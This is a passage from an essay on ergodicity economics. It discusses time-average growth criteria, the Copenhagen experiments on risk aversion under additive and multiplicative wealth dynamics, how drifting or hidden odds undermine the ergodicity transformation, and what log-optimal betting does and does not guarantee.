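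Peters and Adamou's two conditions on long-run rates would not be strict enough by themselves. Let v be ln w below the starting wealth of 1 and 2 ln w above it. This v meets both conditions, because its long-run rate exists and equals the limit of its expected rate, which is −0.053 for a player who stakes everything. A player who starts with 1 and maximises the expected change in v over the next toss would still accept that bet, because the expected change is ½ × 0.811 − ½ × 0.511 = +0.15. The changes in v also have to be stationary, as Peters and Gell-Mann state.

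In *Expected Growth Criterion*, Lawson (2022) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a unique ergodic transformation to represent a person's choices. He aims to show economists which assumptions separate the growth theory from established theories.

### What people do when the dynamics change

Two experiments in Copenhagen tested whether people's risk aversion follows the wealth dynamics. In both, participants first learned what each of nine abstract images did by watching the images raise or lower their wealth. They then chose repeatedly between two gambles, each a fair coin toss between two images. In one session the images added or subtracted fixed amounts, and in the other, new images multiplied wealth by fixed factors. The growth theory predicts a risk aversion of η = 0 in the additive session and η = 1 in the multiplicative one, while a fixed utility function applied to each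 gamble predicts the same η in both sessions.

Meder, Rabe and colleagues ran the first experiment (*Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, 2019). Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues registered the design and analysis of the second before collecting data (*Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, 2026).

| | Meder and colleagues | Skjold and colleagues |
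| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 18 | 58 |
| Choices per session | 312 | 160 |
| Wealth shown during choices | no | yes |
| Estimated η, additive | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Estimated η, multiplicative | 1.15 | 1.06 |
| Mean change in η divided by its standard deviation | 2.9 | 6.0 |

In the second experiment, risk aversion rose in all 58 participants. The 95% interval for the group's η was −0.08 to 0.27 in the additive session and 0.66 to 1.46 in the multiplicative one. The effect of 6.0 standard deviations is extraordinarily large for a behavioural study, partly because Skjold and colleagues fitted all participants jointly. Joint fitting pulls individual estimates towards the group's and so shrinks the standard deviation by which the effect is divided. The estimates of η are more informative than the effect size, and they are close to the prediction.

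Simple choice counts from the first experiment fit the growth theory less well. In 25 of the 312 choices, a player with linear utility and one with log utility would pick different gambles. In those choices, participants took the log player's option 72% of the time in the multiplicative session, as the theory predicts, but also 49% of the time in the additive session, where it predicts they would mostly avoid it.

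Doctor and colleagues criticised a preliminary version of that first experiment. Participants did not see the outcomes of their gambles, and the organisers paid them for ten gambles chosen at random, with limits on total wealth. Multiplied amounts are also harder to judge than added ones, so a dislike of unclear odds could explain the extra caution. Skjold and colleagues answered much of this by displaying wealth, making every choice count and tying payment to final points, but they still applied each utility function to one gamble at a time. Doctor and colleagues had argued that expected utility should apply to the final payment, since participants receive nothing else. Neither experiment tests that version of the theory.

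Other evidence is roughly consistent with this. Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues also compared the two dynamics in *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents* (2022). According to Skjold and colleagues' summary, risk aversion rose under multiplicative dynamics only when people had to decide quickly. Skjold and colleagues also cite an experiment by Haghani and Dewey in which people bet on a biased coin. Players staked about 15% of their wealth on average, compared with the growth-optimal 20%, but stakes varied widely between players.

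People can evidently adapt their risk-taking to the dynamics within minutes and without training in finance or mathematics. Skjold and colleagues excluded anyone who had such training. Personality still played a part, since participants who were more cautious in one session tended to be more cautious in the other (correlation 0.44). None of this bears on whether the behaviour is rational. A participant who judged each image by its proportional effect, and averaged the effects on that scale, would make the same choices without considering the long run. Participants also couldn't lose their own money.

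The experiments didn't involve drift either. Each image kept its effect throughout a session, every gamble was a fair coin toss, and a break and a new set of images separated the two kinds of dynamics.

### When there is no single long run

The case for time-average growth starts from stationary increments, and its premise can fail without them. In the doubling regimes, where the chance of heads alternates between 0.615 and 0.5, a player who stakes everything has no long-run growth rate, so Peters and Adamou's first condition excludes the game. Their underlying criterion requires only some waiting time after which one process is almost certainly ahead. Staking everything is almost certain to be ahead of holding cash after 7,000 rounds, but almost certain to be behind after 15,000. In later regimes the probabilities of these alternating leads get arbitrarily close to 1, so the criterion ranks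 each option above the other. Requiring the lead to last forever removes this contradiction but leaves the two options unranked.

Time-average growth fails as a guide in a different way when the environment is fixed but hidden. Suppose the player in the hidden-bias game, where the chance of heads is permanently 0.7 or 0.4, must commit to one stake before seeing any tosses. Staking everything is best with the first coin and staking nothing is best with the second, so neither stake is almost certain to beat the other. The player could maximise expected log growth, which gives a stake of 47.5%. But that averages over two coins, one of which the player will never toss, and Peters and Gell-Mann argued against averages of this type. The difficulty goes away if the player can change the stake as the tosses reveal the coin, but it remains for decisions that can't be undone.

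The ergodicity transformation has a similar weakness when the dynamics themselves change. If only the odds of the coin drift, the logarithm stays correct. But suppose a person with $100 faces one additive bet, a fair toss to win $95 or lose $90, and will then put whatever they have into an investment that compounds for decades. The bet is good under today's dynamics, with an expected gain of $2.50, but terrible given the compounding that follows. Someone who loses starts compounding with $10 and will always have a tenth of what they would have had without the bet. Expected log wealth falls from 4.61 to 3.79. The right transformation depends on all the dynamics still to come, so a person who doesn't know them can't work it out. The Copenhagen participants did not face this problem because each decision session restarted their wealth at the same level.

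### Beliefs about drift

Expected utility theory can rank any two plans even when the time-average growth rate does not converge. It needs only a probability for every possible history up to the date in question. But someone has to supply those probabilities, including the chance that the odds will change, and a single history may contain very little evidence about that chance.

How much a small doubt about the odds changes the best stake depends on the utility function. Suppose a player has to fix a stake for the next 1,000 rounds and believes the coin is fair, but allows a 1% chance that it now lands heads 70% of the time. With log utility, the best stake rises from 25% to about 26%. With square-root utility, it rises from 50% to 100%, because the winnings in the unlikely case are large enough to dominate expected utility. If the coin is fair after all, typical wealth then falls to less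 than 10⁻²² of its starting value. Pessimistic doubts have a comparable effect on cautious players. A 1% chance that the coin now lands heads only 40% of the time cuts the best stake for η = 2 from 12.5% to about 4.5%, but hardly affects the log player.

Persistence has the same effect. Eden and colleagues show that atypical frequencies become less rare as conditions become more persistent. For the coin that repeats its last result with probability 0.9, a square-root player restricted to one constant stake would raise that stake from 50% to 100%. The log player's best constant stake remains 25%, because it depends only on the long-run frequency of heads.

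Mistaken beliefs about drift therefore do unusually little harm under log utility. That is a good practical reason to adopt it for someone who has no firm tastes about risk and little idea how the odds might change. It won't persuade someone who values wealth by its square root. Eden and colleagues take no position on whether such a person is reasonable, though they mention that Russell calls people "fanatics" if their choices depend on negligible chances of enormous rewards.

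### What the betting guarantee leaves open

Log-optimal betting guarantees that the expected ratio of a rival's wealth to the log-optimal bettor's never exceeds 1. This holds for any finite number of bets and doesn't require stationarity. The square-root player can accept the guarantee and still prefer their own plan, because they care about the square root of their wealth, not its ratio to someone else's. With a fair coin, their wealth is 1.25/1.125 = 10/9 times the log-optimal player's after heads and 0.8/0.9 = 8/9 times after tails, so the expected ratio is exactly 1.

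The guarantee is useful to a fund manager whose clients compare results, or to an organism competing with others for space. A different aim can require a different stake. For example, a player who must repay one and a half times their current wealth after the next toss can't do it by staking 25%, which leaves them with at most 1.125 times that wealth. If they stake everything, they have an even chance of being able to repay.
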